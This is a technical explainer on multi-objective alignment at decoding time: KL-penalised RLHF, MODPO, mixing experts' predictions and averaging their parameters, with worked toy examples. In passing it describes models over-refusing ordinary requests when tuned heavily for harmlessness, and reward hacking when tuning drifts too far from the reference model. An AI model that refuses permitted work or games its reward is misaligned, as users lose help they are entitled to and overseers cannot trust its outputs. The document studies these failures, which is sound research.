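# Multi-objective and user-steerable alignment at decoding time

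## The conflict between objectives and the mathematics the methods share

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then tune it so that its answers suit the people who use it. This second stage is usually called alignment. It commonly targets a single score for how good an answer is, which reflects the average judgement of the people who rated answers for the developer. Multi-objective alignment splits that score into several, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and brevity, and lets someone choose how much each should count. The choice can come after training. Some methods combine several tuned models, or several scoring models, at decoding time, while the model generates text. Others train one model to accept the chosen balance as part of its input.

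Someone has to choose between the objectives because they conflict. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which used "helpful, honest, and harmless" as its criteria for an aligned assistant, noted that helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm to others whenever the user wants help with something harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported this conflict in practice. Some of its models had learned too much harmlessness and too little helpfulness, and the researchers expected such an assistant to be very hard to provoke but not very useful. They traced the problem to how they collected their data. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, and if a flat refusal is the least harmful reply to a risky question, a model learns to refuse quickly and has little room to improve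 after that. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, gives the extreme example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which is harmless but useless. It proposes an assistant that still declines unethical requests but always engages and explains why.

That remedy suggests that some of the conflict comes from how people measure harmlessness. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) goes further and argues that the two aims are not zero-sum, since harmlessness is a necessary part of being helpful. This argument has some merit, because an answer with sensible cautions can do well on both. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found problems with training reward models, which score responses, on both objectives together. A model trained on a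 mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements did not consistently come close to models trained on only one kind, which the paper attributes to interference between the objectives.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give a small example of the trade-off in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They asked a model which animals one can hunt for fun, and varied the balance it was told to strike between helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game from ducks to bears. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer.

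### Tuning a model on a reward

The standard alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the responses' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive high rewards.

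Taken literally, "earn a high reward" is a bad instruction. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the model which maximises average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, so better scoring does not cure it. The cure in general use is a charge for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, p(y|x) for the same probability in the model under training, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training then maximises

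average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the responses the new model gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separation, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that, besides preventing collapse, the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the tuned model barely differs from the reference if β is too large, while a β that is too small leads the model to overfit the reward and lose coherence or wander off topic, a failure called reward hacking.

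This objective has an exact solution, and most of the methods in this field start from it:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tuned probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tuning therefore tilts the reference model towards responses with high reward. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On that reading, training is only one way to reach the tilted distribution. A developer can also change how the reference model generates without training it, for instance by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again.

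The practical obstacle is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. A model computes probabilities one token at a time. At each step it produces logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding to logits, so the tilt can be applied at each step by adjusting the logits. This is generally an approximation, because the formula applies to whole responses.

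A toy case with only three possible responses removes that difficulty. Suppose a user asks something mildly risky, and the model can give a full answer, an answer with cautions, or a refusal. Let β = 1. For helpfulness, the products of reference probability and exp(reward) are 0.5 × e² = 3.695, 0.3 × e^1.5 = 1.345 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each product by their sum, 5.239, gives the response probabilities of the model tuned on helpfulness alone. The same steps with the harmlessness rewards give those of the model tuned on harmlessness alone. A copy of the reference model tuned for a single objective, like each of these two, is called an expert.

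| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.150 |
| Answer with cautions | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.257 | 0.405 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.445 |

The helpfulness expert almost never refuses, while the harmlessness expert refuses nearly half the time. A smaller β moves each expert further from the reference model. At β = 10, the helpfulness expert would give the full answer with probability 0.527, only slightly above the reference model's probability. At β = 0.1, the probability would be 0.996, which is close to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

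### Weights, fronts and hypervolume

Most users presumably want something between the two experts. The balance is usually expressed as a set of preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, represent a person's preferences by a list of such weights, w, and aim to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ and so on. Combining rewards this way is called linear scalarisation, and it is used more for convenience than because people are known to weigh objectives like this. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that conflicting human objectives have no natural scalarisation, and instead maximises one objective while requiring minimum levels of the others.

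With equal weights, the three responses in the toy case have combined rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. Tilting the reference model by these rewards gives probabilities of 0.419, 0.414 and 0.167. The cautious answer becomes more likely, and the other two each lose about a sixth of their probability.

On average, the helpfulness expert scores 1.80 on helpfulness and 0.46 on harmlessness, the harmlessness expert scores 0.91 and 1.50, and the equal-weights model scores 1.46 and 0.96. The reference model scores 1.45 and 0.85, so the equal-weights model dominates it, meaning that it scores higher on both objectives. None of the three tuned models dominates another. A Pareto front is the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and methods in this field are meant to offer users points on it.

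Which points belong to the front depends on which models are allowed. A model that always gave the answer with cautions would earn 1.5 on both objectives, easily beating the equal-weights model and narrowly beating the harmlessness expert. The KL penalty rules it out, because at equal weights its reward of 1.5 comes with a penalty of 1.20, leaving 0.30, whereas the equal-weights model earns 1.21 with a penalty of only 0.03. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that the true front is unknown in real applications and can only be defined relative to a training procedure. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, count closeness to the reference model as an extra objective in some comparisons, because a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger departure from that model.

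Researchers often compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a front dominates, measured from a fixed poor point. In the toy case, with that point at zero on both scales, the two experts dominate an area of 1.77, and adding the equal-weights model raises it to 2.04. A larger hypervolume is normally better, but Rame and colleagues define it as the area between the front and an ideal point, so in their paper lower is better. Hypervolume also depends on where the fixed point is. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the worst scores among the methods they compare, so it depends on which methods they include. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the set-ups match.

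### One training run for every balance

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) tunes a model directly on the weighted reward. Developers train one reward model per objective, choose the weights, and run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards with a KL penalty. Each new set of weights requires another reinforcement learning run. If every weight is positive and training finds the true optimum, the result lies on the front, since any model that improved one objective without worsening the others would have a higher weighted sum. If a weight is zero, this guarantee weakens, because it may be possible to improve that objective without worsening the others.

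Reinforcement learning is costly and often unstable, and Zhou and colleagues argue that conflicting objectives make both problems worse. Their alternative, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), extends the method of Rafailov and colleagues, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO runs the closed form backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β · log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

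The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as a classification task, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

MODPO applies the same trick to the weighted reward. Suppose the data consist of helpfulness comparisons, and a reward model r₂ for harmlessness already exists. Let w₁ be the weight on helpfulness, w₂ the weight on harmlessness, and L(y) the log-ratio log(p/p₀) for response y. For each pair the training loss is

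−log σ( (β/w₁) · [L(preferred) − L(rejected)] − (w₂/w₁) · [r₂(preferred) − r₂(rejected)] )

The second bracket is a margin that corrects for harmlessness. When people preferred the less harmless response, the margin reduces how much the model has to favour it.

In the toy case, the full answer beats the refusal by 2 on helpfulness, so labellers judging helpfulness would choose it 88 per cent of the time. Plain DPO on those judgements would raise the odds of a full answer against a refusal from 2.5 to 1 in the reference model to about 18 to 1. At equal weights, the refusal's lead of 2 on harmlessness exactly cancels the helpfulness gap, and MODPO's loss is lowest when the odds stay at 2.5 to 1, as in the equal-weights model above (0.419 to 0.167). Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that, in theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimal solutions.

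MODPO takes much less compute per model than MORLHF. Zhou and colleagues report 4.0 GPU hours to train one model on a safety task, against 13.8 for MORLHF, and 9.4 against 34.0 on long-form question answering. But MODPO still needs a separate training run for each weighting of the objectives, so the six weightings they used on the safety task required six runs.

The direct solution is impractical for a large public because it requires too many training runs. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work warning that small changes in preference can change the best solution considerably, so the grid of weights has to be fine. With steps of one tenth, two objectives need 11 models, three need 66 and five need 1,001. When Lee and colleagues ran the two-objective case with a 7-billion-parameter model, the 11 MORLHF runs took 101.94 GPU hours, while training one expert per objective took 18.53 in total.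 The developer also has to store every model and keep it ready for use, and a user who changes their mind needs a different one. Shi and colleagues note that objectives are few and easy to list, while the number of possible preferences is unlimited.

### Two disputes

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can go wrong. The target distribution may not match what people want, or the procedure may fail to reach the target. Disagreements about adjustable models divide roughly into the same two kinds.

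Researchers disagree about how to reach the target without a training run for every user. Shi and colleagues train one expert per objective and combine the experts' next-token predictions at every step of generation (prediction mixing). Rame and colleagues also train experts, but merge their parameters into one model before generation (parameter averaging). Reward-guided decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses reward or value models to shift its choice of tokens. Lee and colleagues favour a single model trained to accept the objective weights as an input (a conditioned model). They object that when experts are combined, the intermediate trade-offs come from a rule applied after training, and no training run optimised them. Empirical results are mixed on whether this hurts performance much in practice.

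The other dispute is about who sets the target. Rame and colleagues argue that when developers fix the balance before training, engineers end up making decisions that belong to the people affected, and that letting users decide would be more transparent. This argument is harder to accept for harmlessness than for humour or brevity, because the person harmed may not be the person who chose the setting. Lee and colleagues illustrate their own interface with the instruction "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a question about how to make a bomb. An operator could impose a minimum standard of harmlessness that no user setting can lower, but then someone other than the user has to choose that minimum. The weights themselves are also in doubt because real preferences may not combine linearly, which Zhou and colleagues concede in their list of limitations.

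## The case for mixing the predictions of separately tuned models

Developers wouldn't need to train a new model for every set of weights if they could compute each model's predictions from existing models. Shi and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a few lines of algebra are enough to do this. They call their form of prediction mixing multi-objective decoding (MOD).

The derivation starts from the closed form for a tuned model. If expert i is the exact optimum for its reward r_i, then p_i = p₀ · exp(r_i/β) / Z_i. Now raise each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results:

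p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … = p₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · Z₂^w₂ · …)

The weights sum to one, so the reference probability p₀ appears exactly once. The Z terms are the same for every response to a given prompt, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The right-hand side is then the reference model tilted by the weighted reward, which is the target of MORLHF. The left-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the experts. A developer who already has the experts can therefore serve a new set of weights without a reward model or further training.

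In the toy case with equal weights, multiplying the two experts' probabilities for each option and taking the square root gives about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.13. Dividing each number by their sum gives the same probabilities as training on the averaged reward. Picking one expert at random for each response would be a simpler compromise, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities.

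| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Geometric mean | Random choice of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.705 | 0.150 | 0.419 | 0.428 |
| Answer with cautions | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.414 | 0.331 |
| Refusal | 0.038 | 0.445 | 0.167 | 0.241 |

An arithmetic mean of the two experts' predictions keeps whatever either expert strongly favours, while a geometric mean favours responses that are reasonably probable under both. Choosing one expert at random leads to more refusals and fewer cautious answers than the geometric mean. The random choice scores 1.35 on helpfulness and 0.98 on harmlessness, the average of the two experts' scores. The geometric mean scores 1.46 and 0.96, a gain of 0.11 in helpfulness and a loss of 0.02 in harmlessness.

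Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that a model which averages its components' probabilities cannot beat the best component, because its expected accuracy is the average of theirs. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this limit, and it did better than averaging in tests on tasks such as maths problems and database queries.

Applying the rule is easy: at each step, MOD takes the weighted sum of the experts' logits.

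### What the weights refer to

The algebra assumes that all the experts share one reference model and one value of β. If they were trained with different values of β, the exponent becomes the sum of w_i·r_i/β_i, and an expert trained at β = 0.5 counts twice as much per unit of weight as one trained at β = 1. Doubling every score from the harmlessness reward model before training would likewise double the influence of harmlessness in the mix. The effect of a "50 per cent harmless" setting therefore depends on the β values and reward scales that the developer chose.

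Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found in *PoEM* that this can cause trouble in practice. They use the same product rule to predict what reinforcement learning would produce on a new reward. When the experts' weights do not sum to one, the reference model gets the leftover weight. Two of their training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference as any single expert does. The mix moves less because the experts' departures from the reference partly cancel.

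The toy case has the same pattern. Its experts have KL divergences of 0.14 and 0.30 from the reference, compared with 0.03 for the equal-weights mix. That small shift is correct if training keeps the scale of the averaged reward, but too small if training rescales it. Hamidieh and colleagues compensate by multiplying the combined shift by a strength factor, which for whole responses is equivalent to lowering β.

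### Choosing one response instead of sampling

Shi and colleagues use greedy decoding, taking the token with the highest combined score at each step rather than sampling from the mix. They justify this by changing the problem to finding the response that is most probable under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the response with the highest geometric mean solves this problem for a certain threshold.

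This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the user does not choose the threshold. In the proof, the threshold is the weighted reward of the selected response. The theorem only rules out another response that has at least as much weighted reward and is more probable under the reference model.

When a decoder always chooses the top response, a small change in the weights can also change its output abruptly. In the toy case at equal weights, the full answer beats the answer with cautions by 0.419 to 0.414, so the decoder would give the full answer every time. If the user lowered the weight on helpfulness to 0.49, it would give the answer with cautions every time. Real responses contain many tokens and users ask many questions, so the average effect of a small change should be smoother, but the decoder still loses the variety of the exact mix. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that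 MOD does not yield a sampling policy, so they cannot directly measure its KL divergence from the reference. They offer example responses as evidence that it stays close.

### Penalties other than KL

Shi and colleagues extend the derivation from the KL penalty to a family of penalties called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(p/p₀) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives the usual KL penalty. Some researchers claim that other choices of f preserve more variety in a model's responses.

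At the optimum, the slope of f at the ratio p_i/p₀ equals r_i/β minus a constant. A developer can therefore recover each reward from its expert, up to that constant, take the weighted sum, and convert the result back into a probability. MOD thus uses the geometric mean with the usual KL penalty and a weighted harmonic mean with forward KL, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

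The three means differ most when the experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives a response probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Before rescaling, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3 and the harmonic mean 0.18. A low probability from any one expert lowers the harmonic mean the most, which might be useful when that expert was tuned for harmlessness. However, the theory supports using the harmonic mean only if the developer trained the experts with the forward KL penalty.

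The recovery step fails for some penalties. Shi and colleagues require f to be a barrier function, meaning that its slope is undefined at zero. With the barrier functions they use, the slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimal expert gives every response a nonzero probability. Its probabilities then carry information about the reward of every response, even rare ones. Total variation and chi-squared, two other common measures of divergence, fail the requirement because their slopes at zero are finite.

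Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier function, any method that relies only on the experts can fall short by an arbitrarily large amount. Their example uses no penalty and has four possible responses. The first scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second has these scores reversed. One of the remaining two scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both. Each expert puts all its probability on the response that scores 1 on its own objective. At equal weights, the best response is the one that scores 0.5 on both, but the experts' predictions are the same whether that is the third or the fourth, so no rule for combining them can reliably find it. This result applies to parameter averaging as well as to MOD, and it is a reason not to expect either to work well on experts that were trained with no penalty and collapsed onto a few responses.

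### Imperfect experts

Real training does not reach the exact optimum. Shi and colleagues bound the damage in the KL case. Suppose that for every response, the log-probability under each real expert is within L of its value under the ideal expert. Suppose also that the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, real or ideal, is at most C. Then the mix falls short of the best achievable objective by at most

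2 · exp(C) · L

measured in units of β. In the toy case, C would be about 0.35 if the real experts were roughly as far from the reference as the ideal ones, so the shortfall would be at most about 2.8 times L.

Reassuringly, errors in the experts cannot grow without limit when the experts are combined, but the bound is probably too loose for a developer to learn much from it about real systems. L is the worst error over all possible responses, and log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, comes to 3 over a response of 300 tokens. With C = 1, the bound is then about 16, while the whole objective in the toy case is worth about 1.2. Shi and colleagues also note that their analysis treats the model as a table of probabilities and leaves out the error from approximating that table with a neural network.

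### Three TÜLU models

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment outside the conditions of their theory, using three models from the TÜLU 2 family. CodeTÜLU has 7 billion parameters and was tuned for coding with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The other two have 13 billion parameters each and were tuned with DPO. TÜLU-HH was tuned for safety on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and TÜLU-Ultra was tuned on a dataset of general response quality. The table lists the weights in the order CodeTÜLU, TÜLU-HH, TÜLU-Ultra.

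| Model or weights | Coding (Codex) | Maths (GSM) | Reasoning (BBH) | Toxicity (Toxigen, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU, 7B | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| TÜLU-HH, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| TÜLU-Ultra, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

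The paper reports that, compared with CodeTÜLU, the last mix nearly eliminates toxicity and improves the other three scores by 7.9 to 33.3 per cent. But CodeTÜLU is the most toxic of the three models and by far the worst at maths. Compared with the best individual model on each measure, the last mix is 3.6 points ahead on reasoning and 3.4 ahead on coding, but 5.5 behind on maths and slightly behind on toxicity. This is still a good result for a method that requires no training. All three mixes beat each individual model on reasoning, and the last beats a dedicated coding model at coding.

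The equal-weights mix has the best reasoning score in the table but a lower coding score than any of the three models it combines. A user therefore cannot assume that a mix will score between its component models on every skill. Shi and colleagues say they did not carefully pick these three weightings, but three are too few to show how scores vary with the weights.

The experiment also provides little evidence for the theorem, because models of 7 and 13 billion parameters cannot have started from the same reference model, and CodeTÜLU was not tuned on a reward. Shi and colleagues assume that supervised fine-tuning implicitly optimises some reward. Even under that assumption, multiplying the models' distributions would apply the rewards to a blend of two different starting models, not to a single shared one. The results are better evidence that mixing logits can be useful in practice, even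 when its theoretical justification does not strictly apply.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The derivation is for whole responses, but MOD takes the weighted geometric mean one token at a time, which in general gives a different result.

Suppose two experts each begin a response with token *a* or token *b*, with probability 0.5 for either. After *a*, one expert gives token *x* probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, and the remaining probability goes to token *y*. After *b*, both experts give *x* probability 0.9. At equal weights, the geometric means for the four possible responses are 0.15 for *ax*, 0.15 for *ay*, 0.45 for *bx* and 0.05 for *by*. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives the exact mix, which starts with *a* in 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 per cent of cases. Mixing token by token starts with *a* in 50 per cent of cases, because the first step uses only the experts' identical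 first-token probabilities and does not account for their different predictions after *a*.

The two versions are related by a simple formula:

exact probability of y ∝ token-by-token probability of y × S₁ × S₂ × …

Here S_t is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the weighted geometric means of the experts' next-token probabilities at step t. It equals 1 when the experts agree and is smaller when they disagree. In the example, S_t is 0.6 after a and 1 after b. Token-by-token mixing rescales the probabilities at each step, which removes these factors and gives too much probability to openings after which the experts disagree.

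Something similar could happen with a risky question. Both experts might give a fair probability to opening with "Sure", but the helpfulness expert would follow it with full instructions and the harmlessness expert with a warning or a change of course. After another opening, both might continue with an answer that includes cautions. The exact mix would favour the second opening because the experts agree on what follows it, while the token-level mix would not take that agreement into account.

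The size of the error depends on how much the experts' disagreement varies between possible responses. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the two versions are similar when the factors do not depend on which path the text takes, since the factors then cancel. But small differences compound over many tokens, so if S averages 0.99 per token along one 200-token response and 0.999 along another, token-by-token mixing overstates the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of about six. The KL penalty should limit this error, because experts that stay close to the reference model stay fairly close to each other.

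Shi and colleagues say they can move to greedy token-level decoding "without much performance loss", but they list it among their limitations and suggest that scoring whole responses could help. Their full algorithm partly does this already. It is a beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, scores each by the geometric mean of its probability so far, and returns the finished response with the highest score. These scores are not rescaled at each step, so they retain the factors that token-by-token sampling discards. In the example, a beam of two keeps both a and b after the first step and then correctly picks bx, with 0.45 against 0.15 for either response starting with a. A greedy decoder that started with a could not switch to b. In a long response, however, the best opening may drop out of the beam well before the disagreement appears.

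Chan and colleagues show how much token-by-token mixing can differ from whole-response mixing. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to find people who are both. Token-by-token mixing gave too much probability to generic endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". For 200 completions, they then compared each method's scores with the probabilities GPT-2 assigns after a prompt that asks directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for whole-response mixing and 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero, for token-by-token mixing.

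This experiment is a hard case for token-level mixing because the two prompts lead to mostly different names. Experts tuned from one reference model with a KL penalty would usually agree on most tokens. The experiment shows that the error can be severe, but it is weak evidence about the error in a typical mix of helpfulness and harmlessness experts.

### Correcting the error

The exact correction predates language-model alignment. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) derived it in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* for agents that learn to control simulated bodies. Such an agent assigns each action a value, which is the total reward expected to follow. A weighted sum of two agents' values is too high if the agents would later choose different actions, because it assumes that both can get their best outcome at once. Hunt and colleagues prove that subtracting a term for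 this future divergence makes the combination optimal. In the two-token example with β = 1, that term is −log 0.6 = 0.51 for a and zero for b, which restores the exact split of 37.5 to 62.5.

But the term has to be estimated. Hunt and colleagues train a function to predict it for any weighting of two objectives, which reintroduces some of the training that mixing was supposed to avoid. They report that estimation becomes significantly harder with more than two objectives.

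Chan and colleagues instead correct the error during generation, using sequential Monte Carlo. The program generates several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. Each particle has a weight that measures how far the token-level mix has over- or under-produced it. When the weights become too uneven, the program resamples, which tends to drop particles with low weights and copy those with high ones. In the example, about half the particles start with "a". At the next step, their weights are multiplied by 0.6 while the other weights stay the same, so the weighted share of "a" falls to 37.5 per cent. The method converges on the exact mix as the number of particles grows.

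The experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and combined either two prompts for one model or two different models. For products, closer approximations to the exact mix generally went with higher accuracy. However, the tasks all had answers that a program could mark right or wrong, and none involved open-ended writing or dialogue, where people are most likely to want adjustable preferences. The method also requires considerable computation. With two models and the ten particles used in most experiments, each step takes about twenty next-token predictions, although they can run in parallel.

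*MAVIS* (2025) trains a value model for each objective to estimate future reward, using text from increasingly well-aligned versions of the language model. It then combines the value models using weights the user supplies. Estimating future reward helps with a single objective. But if the combination is a weighted sum of values that are each optimal for their own objective, the result of Hunt and colleagues implies that the sum still overestimates the achievable value wherever the objectives later conflict.

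It is unclear whether the correction is usually worth the extra computation. Hamidieh and colleagues compare the uncorrected token-level rule with models trained on the combined rewards. They report that the rule recovers most of the gain from reinforcement learning, often with errors comparable to the difference between two training runs on the same reward. In one test on maths problems, they mixed an expert trained for correct answers with one trained for response length, and the mix came close to the trained models on both measures. Most of these experiments used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Still, they suggest that the error is often small when the experts share a reference model, and that developers should measure it before using particles or extra training to correct it.

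### What mixing requires

The experts in MOD can differ in size and architecture, as the TÜLU models did, but they must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because MOD adds the scores that different models give to the same token. Chan and colleagues remove this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities over bytes, the units in which computers store text. This takes more steps per response and more computation per step.

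The extra computation is harder to avoid. Every expert has to process the text and make a prediction at every step, so three objectives need roughly three times the computation of one model of the same size. *Merge and Guide* (2025) criticises MOD for the time and memory this takes, and for relying too heavily on what the fixed experts can already do. Shi and colleagues accept that memory use is relatively high, and reduce it by storing each expert as a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to a shared model, or by spreading the experts across machines. Each expert still needs its own pass when adapters are used.

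They also derive, but do not test, a method that needs less computation for large models. A developer would tune small experts from a small reference model, then take the weighted difference between the experts' logits and the reference's logits and add it to the logits of a large untuned model. The large model would run only once per token. This assumes that the change in logits learned by the small models also suits the large one.

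These drawbacks may be acceptable for a service with few objectives and many users, since changing the weights on the objectives requires no training and takes effect immediately. Averaging the experts' parameters keeps that advantage and needs only one forward pass per token, but Shi and colleagues prove that it lacks MOD's optimality guarantee.

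## The case for averaging the parameters of separately tuned models

Averaging the experts' parameters produces a single model to run, no matter how many objectives it covers. Rame and colleagues call this method rewarded soups, after "model soups", an earlier practice of averaging versions of one model that were tuned for the same task with different settings.

The experts all start from the same reference model. To serve a particular trade-off, the developer takes non-negative coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on that sum to one, and computes

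θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

where θ₁ stands for all the parameters of the first expert, θ₂ for those of the second, and so on. Each parameter of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the experts. The simplest choice is to set the coefficients equal to the user's preference weights w. Alternatively, the developer can try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep whichever scores best on what the user wants.

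Adding an objective takes one more training run and leaves the existing experts as they are. However, the experts must share an architecture and a starting point, whereas MOD needs only a shared tokenizer. Users with different settings also need different parameters, so a service cannot batch their requests as easily as with one fixed model.

The average of two good models could be a bad one, because a real network's logits depend on its parameters through many layers of multiplication and other nonlinear steps. If the only parameters in the toy case were the logits of the three responses, averaging the experts' parameters would average their logits, which gives exactly the right equal-weights model.

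### Two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues say openly that their method rests on two hypotheses, which they support mainly with experiments. One is linear mode connectivity. Let R_k(θ) be the average score on objective k of a model with parameters θ. The hypothesis is that, for every objective and every set of coefficients,

R_k(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …) ≥ a₁R_k(θ₁) + a₂R_k(θ₂) + …

The right-hand side is the score a developer would get by picking an expert at random for each response, with the coefficients as probabilities. Linear mode connectivity therefore means that, on every objective, the averaged model does at least as well as this random choice.

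Even the exact equal-weights model in the toy case narrowly fails this standard on harmlessness, with 0.96 against 0.98. On a plot of the two scores, it still lies above the straight line between the experts, because its gain in helpfulness is larger than its shortfall in harmlessness. Rame and colleagues test the hypothesis by checking that the averaged models lie above this line, a slightly weaker condition than the inequality they state.

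The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is much more ambitious. It holds that for any trade-off on the Pareto front, some set of coefficients gives an averaged model with the same scores. If this is true, every user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards has an optimal average, though its coefficients need not equal the user's weights.

### What theory supports

Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions of both hypotheses under the assumption that rewards are quadratic, falling from their peak in proportion to squared distance in parameter space. A smooth function is roughly quadratic over a small enough region, so the assumption is reasonable if tuning moves the parameters only a little.

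In the simplest case, each reward falls equally fast in every direction, at a rate η_i:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Setting the gradient of the weighted reward to zero shows that each user's best model is an average of the experts, with coefficients proportional to w_i·η_i. The user's weights w are the right coefficients only if the rates η_i are equal. If the harmlessness reward falls four times as fast as the helpfulness reward, a user who wants equal weights needs coefficients of 0.2 for the helpfulness expert and 0.8 for the harmlessness expert.

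In a more realistic case, each reward falls faster in some directions than in others. Rame and colleagues analyse two rewards whose Hessians (the matrices of second derivatives, which describe curvature) are co-diagonalisable, meaning they share the same principal directions. Here the averaged parameters are only guaranteed to be close to optimal, and the guarantee weakens as the two rewards' curvatures differ more.

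Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example of this kind with only two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The rewards have the same curvature in x, but r₂ is four times as steep in y. Xie and colleagues compare the plain average of the two experts with the true optimum at equal weights. They also compare it with the average of two experts trained on mixed rewards (40 per cent r₁ and 60 per cent r₂, and the reverse). The table also gives the scores and the best model that any average of the original experts could reach.

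| Model | Parameters (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Equal-weights reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Expert for r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Average with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best possible average, coefficients 0.29 and 0.71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Average of the mixed-reward experts | (2, −0.58) | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.60 |
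| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

Linear mode connectivity holds here, since the plain average scores −2 and −5 while a random choice of expert would score −4 and −10. Pareto optimality fails because the true optimum is not on the line between the experts. Using the user's weights as coefficients loses 0.9 in reward. Better coefficients would recover about 0.64 of that, but no average of these two experts can recover the rest. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from the choice of coefficients, which a developer can improve by testing several sets.

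### Experiments on text and images

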